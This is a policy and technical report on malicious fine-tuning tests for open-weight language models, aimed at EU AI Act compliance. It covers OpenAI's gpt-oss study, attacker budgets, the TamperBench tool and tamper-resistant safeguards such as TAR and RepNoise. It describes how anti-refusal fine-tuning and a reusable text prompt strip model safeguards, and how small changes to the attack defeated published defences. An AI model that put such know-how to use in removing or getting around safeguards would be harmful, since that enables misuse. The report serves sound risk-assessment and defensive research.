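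Excluding the EU from a model's licence could change who counts as its provider. The Commission treats a company that builds a model into a system and sells that system in the EU as the model's provider if the original developer first supplied the model outside the EU and ruled out its distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". A licence clause may not be enough if people in the EU can still download the weights, because the Commission also considers a model to be on the market once someone uploads it to a public site for download.

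## How is a malicious fine-tuning test done, and who does one?

In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer chooses a kind of attacker to imitate, trains a copy of the model as that attacker would, and measures how well the result performs dangerous tasks. OpenAI published a detailed account of such a test for gpt-oss in 2025. Few other developers have reported one, although free software now makes simpler versions easy to run.

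### What the test tries to measure

Attackers have limited money, computing power and time. Call that limit the budget, B. Every attack a that someone could carry out has a cost and produces a model with some score on a set of harmful tasks. The test tries to estimate the highest score that any affordable attack could reach:

R(B) = max score(a), over all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B

A larger budget can't lower R(B), because someone with €100,000 can still carry out an attack that costs €1,000. Jailbreak prompts also count as attacks. Prompt-only testing searches only these, so its best result can't exceed R(B) for an attacker who can afford the same prompts.

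A tester can't try every attack, because changing the training examples, the number of training steps or the learning rate (which controls how far each step shifts the weights) makes a different attack. If a tester tries three attacks that cost less than €10,000 each and they score 31%, 44% and 40%, the tester knows that R(€10,000) is at least 44%. A fourth attack might reach 60%, and no number of lower scores would rule that out.

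Simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound than prompting does on what someone could extract from the weights. Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds," but an upper bound would require proof that no affordable attack does better, and nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model.

If testers are better equipped than the attackers they have in mind, and their scores stop rising as they add new methods, R(B) is probably not far above their best score. Readers can judge this only if the testers describe what they tried as well as what they found.

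Random error can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose 40 versions of an attack all have a true score of 50%, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3 percentage points. The highest of the 40 measured scores will then be about 56% by luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another, known as a held-out set. Held-out tasks also prevent a model from scoring well by memorising the answers in training.

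### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* used a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data in a dangerous field, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could give gpt-oss a great deal of further training.

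The researchers imitated this attacker by using the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Most real attackers would have worse tools, so the study is less likely to have greatly underestimated what they could achieve.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The researchers left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the framework's "High" level and they doubted a little more training would change that. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats.

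The researchers began with anti-refusal training, which brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%. They tested the resulting model separately in the later experiments to distinguish the effect of losing refusals from the effect of gaining skill.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked through problems. The training data combined public and in-house question sets with exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They added the exercises because the model was furthest behind human experts at this task in early experiments. A novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data.

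For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to help decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could browse the web and might have looked up published solutions, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to list sites that contained solutions. They blocked those sites and any page that contained the answer to a challenge, and saw no cheating.

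For TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests, experts with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online. They described what happened when someone performed a step wrongly, and the model had to identify the mistake. The test contained 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other experts answered one question per procedure to provide a human comparison.

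The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

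### What the study found

| Test | What the model has to do | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Rose from 0%, because the released model refused, to above the expert baseline of about 20%; below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point above o3 |
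| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | Above the other open-weight models, below o3 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Break into prepared systems | Slight rise, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

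In biology, fine-tuning improved many scores substantially, but the researchers attribute most of the gains to anti-refusal training and the web browser, which are the easiest parts of the attack to copy. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

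Neither of these changes helped much in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches.

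The researchers tried three other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from another OpenAI model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and gave it repeated attempts. None added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated what many more attempts would achieve, using the formula

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

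p is the chance of success on one attempt. The attempts are independent if α equals 1, but if α is below 1, they tend to fail for the same reasons, so each extra attempt helps less. The researchers estimated from the scores they had that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. An attacker on a live system would find it hard to stay unnoticed after so many failures.

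OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Their datasets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, the cybersecurity data contained no real-world zero-days, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. The model used basic tools, while other researchers have gotten better results with more elaborate systems that divide a task among several agents. The developers had also filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data, so an attacker might gain something by training the model on that material. Whether such filtering works is still in dispute.

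The choice of tests adds uncertainty. Most of the tests used harmless questions that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous work, and a high score on them doesn't show that someone could complete an attack. Some cybersecurity results also had margins of error several percentage points wide.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. A fair comparison would use the same budget for both models:

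added capability = R(B) for gpt-oss − R(B) for the rival

The study instead compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival models that had not been fine-tuned for the purpose. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which erred on the side of caution for a company deciding whether to release it. The comparison also doesn't show how dangerous someone could make DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 with the same effort.

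The conclusions date from August 2025, when OpenAI's strongest released models were well below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new closed model, Astra, had reached "Critical", meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Being less capable than o3 is therefore much less significant than it was in August 2025.

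Open-weight models have also improved. Amazon (2026) reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 71.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, it scored only 35.7%, compared with Astra's 67.9%. Even so, cybersecurity training may help a 2026 model more than it helped gpt-oss, which was held back mostly by weak planning and tool use. Developers have worked hard on both since then.

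### Which other developers report such tests?

Casper and colleagues examined what developers had reported by October 2025. They chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a language or multimodal model that year, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model family. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included tampering tests. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, didn't mention any. The reports they read on image and video generators didn't either. But six of the ten language-model families had at least brief documentation on curating training data for safety.

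The survey covers only what developers reported, and some may have run tests without publishing them. It also doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act, because several of the models came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and some, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llada, are much too small to be likely systemic-risk models. Still, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

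Three large releases from late 2026 show what developers have publicised since then. Mistral offered Large 4 through an API on 6 October and published the weights at the end of the month. It reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, averaged over three public sets of prompts. This was the highest rate Mistral measured among open models, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

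Those figures are for models with their refusals intact. They are a poor guide to how the weights would behave in an attacker's hands, because tampering can erase the differences between models. In the TamperBench experiments, the base version of an older model, Mistral-7B, had a harmfulness score of 0.31 before tampering, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. After the most effective attack on each, the difference had almost disappeared.

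*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI cut hacking data to limit the model's capability before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's launch post as unusually frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, or code that takes advantage of a security flaw. A measure of this ability is more useful than a refusal rate for judging an open-weight release, but only a test that tries to train the skill back in can show how cheaply someone could do so.

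Outside researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) soon tested the model's refusals in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when a short, reusable piece of text was added, without any change to the weights. An attacker may therefore not need fine-tuning to get past this model's refusals, but the test doesn't measure what new skills fine-tuning could add.

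Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Its announcement leads with benchmark scores and promotes customers' ability to adapt the model with their own data, which malicious fine-tuning also requires. OpenAI doesn't seem to have a current successor to gpt-oss, though the evidence is weak: Amazon compared Ergo with six other open-weight models on its own tasks, and none came from OpenAI.

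Launch announcements aren't enough to tell whether Mistral, Moonshot or Amazon ran fine-tuning tests, since developers may report the results elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, published its gpt-oss results in a separate paper. If Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model, Mistral has to explain its elicitation methods to the AI Office because it signed the Code, but Moonshot has made no such commitment.

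At least one developer, Z.AI, has endorsed the practice since the survey. It co-wrote the November 2026 framework in which Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Their account of Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 mentions safety evaluations only in general terms. They also recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, available tools or release method. Under that recommendation, a developer that had tested a model for use through an API would have to reconsider its tests before publishing the weights.

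### What tools exist, and what do they leave out?

A developer can run a test with existing toolkits. With TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, a tester supplies a model and a list of attacks. The software runs the attacks, searches automatically for effective training settings, and measures how harmful the model's answers are and how much general ability it retains. The Safety Gap Toolkit, from Dombrowski and colleagues, removes a model's safeguards and measures its dangerous knowledge and how readily it complies with harmful requests.

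The TamperBench results show why a tester should run several attacks. The most effective attack overall combined fine-tuning with a type of jailbreak prompt, but it produced the highest harmfulness score on only 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

Testers also have to decide how much of the model's general ability an attacker would sacrifice. When Hossain and colleagues raised their limit on this loss from 10% to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the small Qwen3 models. Neither limit is obviously correct, because someone who wants a general assistant for a complicated project would care about the loss, while someone who wants abusive text might not.

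Which attack appears worst may also depend on the safety test used. Harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT, the grader used in the main experiments, correlated with those on three other safety tests at only 0.54 to 0.71. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which measures general ability, agreed more closely with those on similar tests. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

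Hossain and colleagues tested whether tampering could remove a model's refusals. Their largest omission is that they didn't test whether it could teach a model dangerous skills or restore knowledge that its developer had kept out. Someone could use TamperBench to study missing knowledge, but would still have to find suitable training data and tests. OpenAI used partly in-house data and training software in its study of gpt-oss, so outsiders can't simply repeat that study on another model.

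The size of some models is a further obstacle. Most of the TamperBench results come from models with up to 8 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion, according to its Hugging Face page. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs more memory. Nine attacks with 40 trials each would require 360 runs. The developer of such a model would probably search for good settings on a smaller model and repeat only the most promising attacks at full size, though the best settings may differ between the two models.

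Casper and colleagues also point out that the toolkits don't cover every kind of tampering. Attackers can merge models, compress them or train one model on another's answers, but researchers have rarely studied these methods as deliberate attacks on tampering defences.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the resources an attack uses. They may count training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, and the choice can change how secure a model appears. Resistance to thousands of training steps may be less impressive than it sounds, since Casper and colleagues note that running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right data could cost far more, so R(B) has little meaning unless the tester says what B includes.

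Independent researchers can fill some of these gaps after a release because they have the weights. But Casper and colleagues warn that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Tests after release also come too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

### Can a rare practice be the state of the art?

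The AI Act requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. A provider might object that a test can't be state of the art if only one of ten leading developers has reported doing it.

That confuses the state of the art with common practice. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a method can qualify before most providers adopt it. If a method had to be common first, providers could keep the standard low by not testing. The Act doesn't define the term, but its ordinary meaning also points to the most advanced methods available.

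To treat an unusual method as state of the art, a provider needs some reason to think that it gives better evidence and that people outside the laboratory that invented it can use it. Anti-refusal training meets both conditions because it reveals capabilities that refusals hide, many research groups have used it, and the tools are free. In late 2026, a provider of an open-weight model would find it hard to argue that a test was state of the art without anti-refusal training or an equivalent, such as a helpful-only version of the model.

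Harmful-capability training is a harder case. The gpt-oss study shows that a developer can do this training, but it is one detailed example from a company with exceptional resources. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and the cybersecurity gains were within the margin of error. A provider could reasonably argue that testing a helpful-only version with good tools would have produced nearly the same result for gpt-oss. The provider would need evidence to argue the same about a newer model, particularly if its developer had deliberately reduced a dangerous skill before release.

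Casper and colleagues write that standard procedures for tampering tests don't yet exist. Until they do, two competent testers could report very different results for the same model.

### Containing what the test creates

If the test works, the developer has a model more dangerous than the one it plans to publish. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could leak them. The risk depends on the kind of training and on what the developer does next.

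A test version that has only lost its refusals adds little danger if the developer then publishes the original model, because anyone can cheaply make a similar copy. But if the test persuades the developer not to publish, the test version may be the most dangerous copy of the model, and a thief would get the capabilities the developer decided to withhold.

Training harmful capabilities into a model creates a more lasting hazard. Even after the original weights are public, a stolen test version could save an attacker the cost of data, computing and failed experiments. For an attack on the scale of the gpt-oss study, the savings could be worth millions of dollars. The specialist training data needs protection for the same reason.

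OpenAI kept the fine-tuned weights of gpt-oss private and described the training only in general terms. Its researchers judged that the benefit of explaining their approach outweighed the risk of helping attackers. Publishing a toolkit such as TamperBench involves a similar trade-off because attackers can download it too, although most of what it automates was already in published research.

Testers can reduce the danger by choosing safer tasks. They often don't need a model to produce a working plan for an attack, because harmless questions can measure many of the same skills. In cybersecurity, they can use simulated networks instead of real targets. These substitutes make the results less certain, as the gpt-oss researchers acknowledged.

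Internet access needs particular care. The gpt-oss researchers gave the model a web browser during cybersecurity training and blocked pages that would have let it cheat. Blocking those pages protects the test's validity, but it isn't designed to keep a capable hacking agent away from other people's computers. Testers could give a stronger model saved copies of web pages on a network with no outside connection.

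A developer can also limit who has access to the test version, let outside experts query it without giving them the weights, and delete it afterwards. The Code's security duties for signatories probably cover the test version too, even after the original model is public, because publishing the original doesn't make the more dangerous version public.

Deleting the fine-tuned model means nobody can examine it again if the AI Office questions the results or a better test appears. Keeping the training settings, scores and sample answers preserves some evidence without the weights, though the settings and data could help an attacker rebuild the model. A small developer without secure facilities may have good reason to stop at anti-refusal training and ask a better-equipped laboratory or a government institute to do the rest.

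## How strong an attacker should the test assume?

A fine-tuning test should assume an attacker with stated limits on money, skill and time. Without limits, every open-weight model would fail. If the limits are too tight, the test would pass models that a few competent people could make dangerous. The result also depends on the baseline, because a dangerous model can add little to what earlier releases made possible.

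### Why the attacker needs a limit

Providers can reasonably object that if a test doesn't limit how much fine-tuning the attacker can do, every model will fail, and the AI Office will learn nothing about which releases are dangerous. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this harder.

An attacker with unlimited money doesn't need the released model, because they could train their own. A release matters because it makes a dangerous model cheaper to obtain. Suppose a model that scores 60% on a set of harmful tasks would cost $50 million to build from scratch, but $200,000 to make from published weights. The release saves the attacker $49.8 million. A test that ignored cost would not measure that saving.

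This suggests limiting the attacker's budget to less than it would cost to build a comparable model alone. OpenAI's assumed attacker for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure computing budget, was below that limit. Within the limit, a provider can report the best score it reached at each of several budgets, which gives a regulator more information than a single pass or fail.

An attacker's strength depends on more than money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, finances and time. The research organisation RAND used similar attributes to define five tiers of attackers who might steal a model's weights. Its second tier includes a single security-literate person with a few weeks, their own equipment and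 up to $10,000.

Developers are often vaguer about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026. The company Magic described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and four of the twelve described no attacker for weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly not published such descriptions.

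Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

### One model, three attackers

Suppose a rented chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. One dollar then buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a dollar pays for training on about 1.1 million tokens. The scores below are invented, and the provider considers the model too dangerous to publish if it scores 50% or more.

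| Attacker | Computing budget | Training it buys | Score on dangerous tasks | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $50 | 57 million tokens | 31% | Yes |
| Skilled group | $20,000 | 23 billion tokens | 44% | Yes |
| Well-funded team | $2 million | 2.3 trillion tokens | 58% | No |

The weights are the same in every row, but whether the model passes depends on the assumed attacker and the safety margin. With a margin of 10 points, the limit falls to 40% and the model also fails against the skilled group.

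The hobbyist's 31% is misleading, however, because if the skilled group uploads its model, the hobbyist gets a model that scores 44% and doesn't have to train anything. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. They argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any single tier.

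A well-funded criminal team might keep its fine-tuned model private. But the gpt-oss researchers point out that training a model for legitimate science or security work can also give it dangerous skills, and a company that did such training might publish the model.

For these reasons, a provider of an open-weight model should assume at least the skilled group. It should add the well-funded team if its risk scenarios include one, since the Code requires signatories to match the relevant misuse actors. The provider may have reason to leave that team out of some scenarios, though. In a policy Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A team with millions of dollars can hire specialists, so a model may add less to what the team could already do.

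### What holds real attackers back

Computing power is a weak barrier to fine-tuning small and medium-sized models. The skilled group in the example can pay to train on 23 billion tokens, probably far more specialist text than it could collect. Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to generate many answers during training. The largest models are also harder to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from malicious changes to frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who have the necessary hardware and expertise.

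The evidence is mixed on whether attackers could get useful training data. Some of the biology data in the gpt-oss study would have been hard for a novice to assemble, but o3 made the exercises in finding laboratory mistakes by inserting errors into protocols from the internet. For anti-refusal training, Tse and colleagues cite research in which a safety-trained model wrote the harmful examples itself. Training on the laboratory exercises didn't bring gpt-oss up to the expert baseline, so data can also be less useful than an attacker hopes.

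Anti-refusal training takes little skill in machine learning, since the tools are free and, as Hossain and colleagues note, methods that need little computing have made tampering more accessible. Skill probably matters more for harmful-capability training, and OpenAI's results don't show how much a skilled group with public tools could achieve.

Attackers also need tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a job. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those with only ordinary internet search. This is strong evidence that models can supply knowledge a novice lacks. But the trial tested knowledge, and a person who answers well may still fail in a laboratory.

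In cybersecurity, attackers who have a working exploit are often held back by the rest of the operation. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that finding an exploit is only one of several steps, and that the attacker must still get a victim to visit a prepared website.

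Lambert argued that an accidental release of the weights of Claude Mythos, a closed model that was unusually good at hacking, would have accelerated existing risks without transforming them. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted feeling nervous about it.

These barriers make harm less likely at a given test score. Providers should account for them when setting the danger limit, but should not also assume a weaker attacker, because that would count the barriers twice.

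### How the tiers shift after release

A budget that seems realistic on the day of release can soon become outdated. The skilled group's $20,000 would pay for twenty exploits at $1,000 each. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that a full-length run of a long attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as the other two. Attackers may not need to rent chips. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

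AI can also replace some expertise, as o3 did when it wrote the flawed protocols for the gpt-oss study. A coding agent that can set up and repair a training run would give a skilled group some of the abilities of a professional team.

If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of g each year, then

cost after t years = cost today / g^t

At g = 10, the well-funded team's $2 million attack would cost $20,000 after two years, which the skilled group could afford. At g = 2, the same fall would take between six and seven years. Nobody can know g in advance, but published weights remain available while costs fall. A provider should therefore test with a larger budget than its likely attackers have today, and state how many years of falling costs the extra budget is meant to cover.

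### Marginal and absolute risk

Once a provider has a score, it needs something to compare it with. Absolute risk is the total danger that people could cause with the model. Marginal risk is the difference the release makes:

marginal risk = risk if the model is released − risk if it is not

The result can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

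Marginal risk has broad support as a measure for open releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus in its favour. OpenAI treated it as more important for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. This approach makes sense because withholding a model prevents little harm if equally capable ones are already available.

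The weakness is that the baseline rises as better open-weight models are released. If the best one scores 38% on a set of dangerous tasks, and each of the next five releases scores three points more than the one before, the baseline rises to 53%.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 44% | 3 points | 6 points |
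| Third | 47% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 50% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 53% | 3 points | 15 points |

A rule allowing any release within five points of the previous best would let all five through, while an absolute limit requiring scores below 50% would stop the fourth and fifth. If five companies published the models, each could truthfully say that its release had changed very little. With measurement errors of several points, some might be unable to show that their model was more capable than the one before.

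OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem in the gpt-oss study, warning that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach high or critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry undetected. It also finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance, so a "small" marginal risk at one company may not mean the same at another.

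An absolute limit also has a drawback. If a developer outside the EU publishes the fourth model anyway, stopping the fifth prevents only the harm that the last three points would add, while the fifth model's provider loses the whole release. But if that always justified publishing, no limit would hold. A sensible compromise is to use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a release and absolute risk to decide when to block it.

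Tse and colleagues come close to this. They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it, but also recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. The Code puts more weight on absolute risk too, since its tiers depend on what a model can do and signatories must judge whether the risk itself is acceptable.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

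Closed models complicate the baseline because they are usually more capable than open-weight ones. If a provider counts them as existing alternatives, almost any open-weight release will seem to add nothing. But users of a closed model generally face monitoring and account bans, so attackers can't use it as freely as an open-weight model. The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how soon people can have similar capabilities without those controls.

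| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, but it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

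The cybersecurity figure for October comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models, including Claude Mythos, had made in April. According to Lambert, GLM-5.3 had reached that level by the autumn.

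AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A few months may be enough to fix a browser, but many organisations replace old equipment far more slowly. The lag also shows providers how quickly a comparison with other open-weight models goes out of date. A comparison made in August, for example, may be useless for a release in December.

### What testing costs small developers

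Few small companies or university groups are likely to have the duty, though they could reasonably worry that only large companies can afford these tests. At the prices assumed above, 10^25 FLOP of training would cost about $21 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups expected no more than about 15 providers to have the duty, and a university group that only fine-tunes someone else's model will almost never be one of them.

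For a developer that does cross the threshold, anti-refusal training costs very little. The run of 3 × 10^18 FLOP estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model would use about $6 of computing in theory, though in practice the hardware needed to hold such a model would cost more. Staff and good tests cost more than the computing. To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory protocols from experts and kept only about half after quality checks. A small developer would need to rely on shared tests instead of building its own.

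Harmful-capability training at the highest tier costs much more. A $2 million test would add nearly a tenth to the cost of a $21 million training run. That may be proportionate for a model that scores 44% against a limit of 50%, but it would be hard to justify for one that scores 10% after testers remove its refusals and give it good tools. Small developers could start with the cheaper attacks and move to the next tier only if the model scores close to the limit.

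More small developers could still come under this duty. As computing gets cheaper, more of them will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, while their models fall further behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exempt those developers from the tests without weakening the tests for the most capable models.

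## Can safeguards be made to survive fine-tuning?

If malicious fine-tuning makes a model too dangerous to publish, its developer can withhold the weights or try to build in safeguards that survive the fine-tuning. No known safeguard can stop an attacker who has enough data and computing power. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked best so far, although the model can still use such material if someone supplies it. Most other defences have failed when outside researchers tested them, often after only small changes to the attack.

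### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the model, for a given amount of effort by the attacker. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to increase it with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The idea is to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust the weights until the attacks achieve little.

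The developer begins by adding an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that text on the subject produced scrambled activity inside the model. The training software then repeated these steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. These steps are the inner loop.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts dangerous text.
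3. Estimate which change to the original weights would have left the attacked copy less confident, and which change would keep the model's behaviour on harmless text the same.
4. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

The full cycle is the outer loop, and it ran 750 times. Its goal is to find weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_attack(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

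L_attack is high when the attacked copies still predict dangerous text with confidence. L_retain is high when the model has become worse at harmless text or processes it differently. The two λ values set the balance between these two losses. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect a copy 64 steps later is impractical, so TAR uses an approximation in which the change carries over intact.

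The choice of L_attack made a large difference. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

On the WMDP-Bio biology test, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the score averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. A model treated with RMU, an older method, rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

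TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that needs little compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### How small changes to the attack broke the claims

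In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that harmful questions produce something close to random noise inside it. They used the developers' published versions and attacked them only by fine-tuning, which both defences were meant to resist.

| Change to the test | Defence | Developers' result | Result after the change |
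|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training examples and run the attack five times | RepNoise | Refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples | At two of the three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
| Run each of three attacks five times | TAR | WMDP-Bio accuracy near 25% after two attacks and about 45% after the third | Over 60% in the best run of every attack |
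| Ask the questions in chat format and read the full answers | TAR, first version | About 25%, with no attack | Over 45%, with no attack |

The RepNoise developers' software presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the attack could have only one outcome. With shuffling, the attack failed in some runs and succeeded in others. An attacker can keep the best run. If an attack works 30% of the time, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success.

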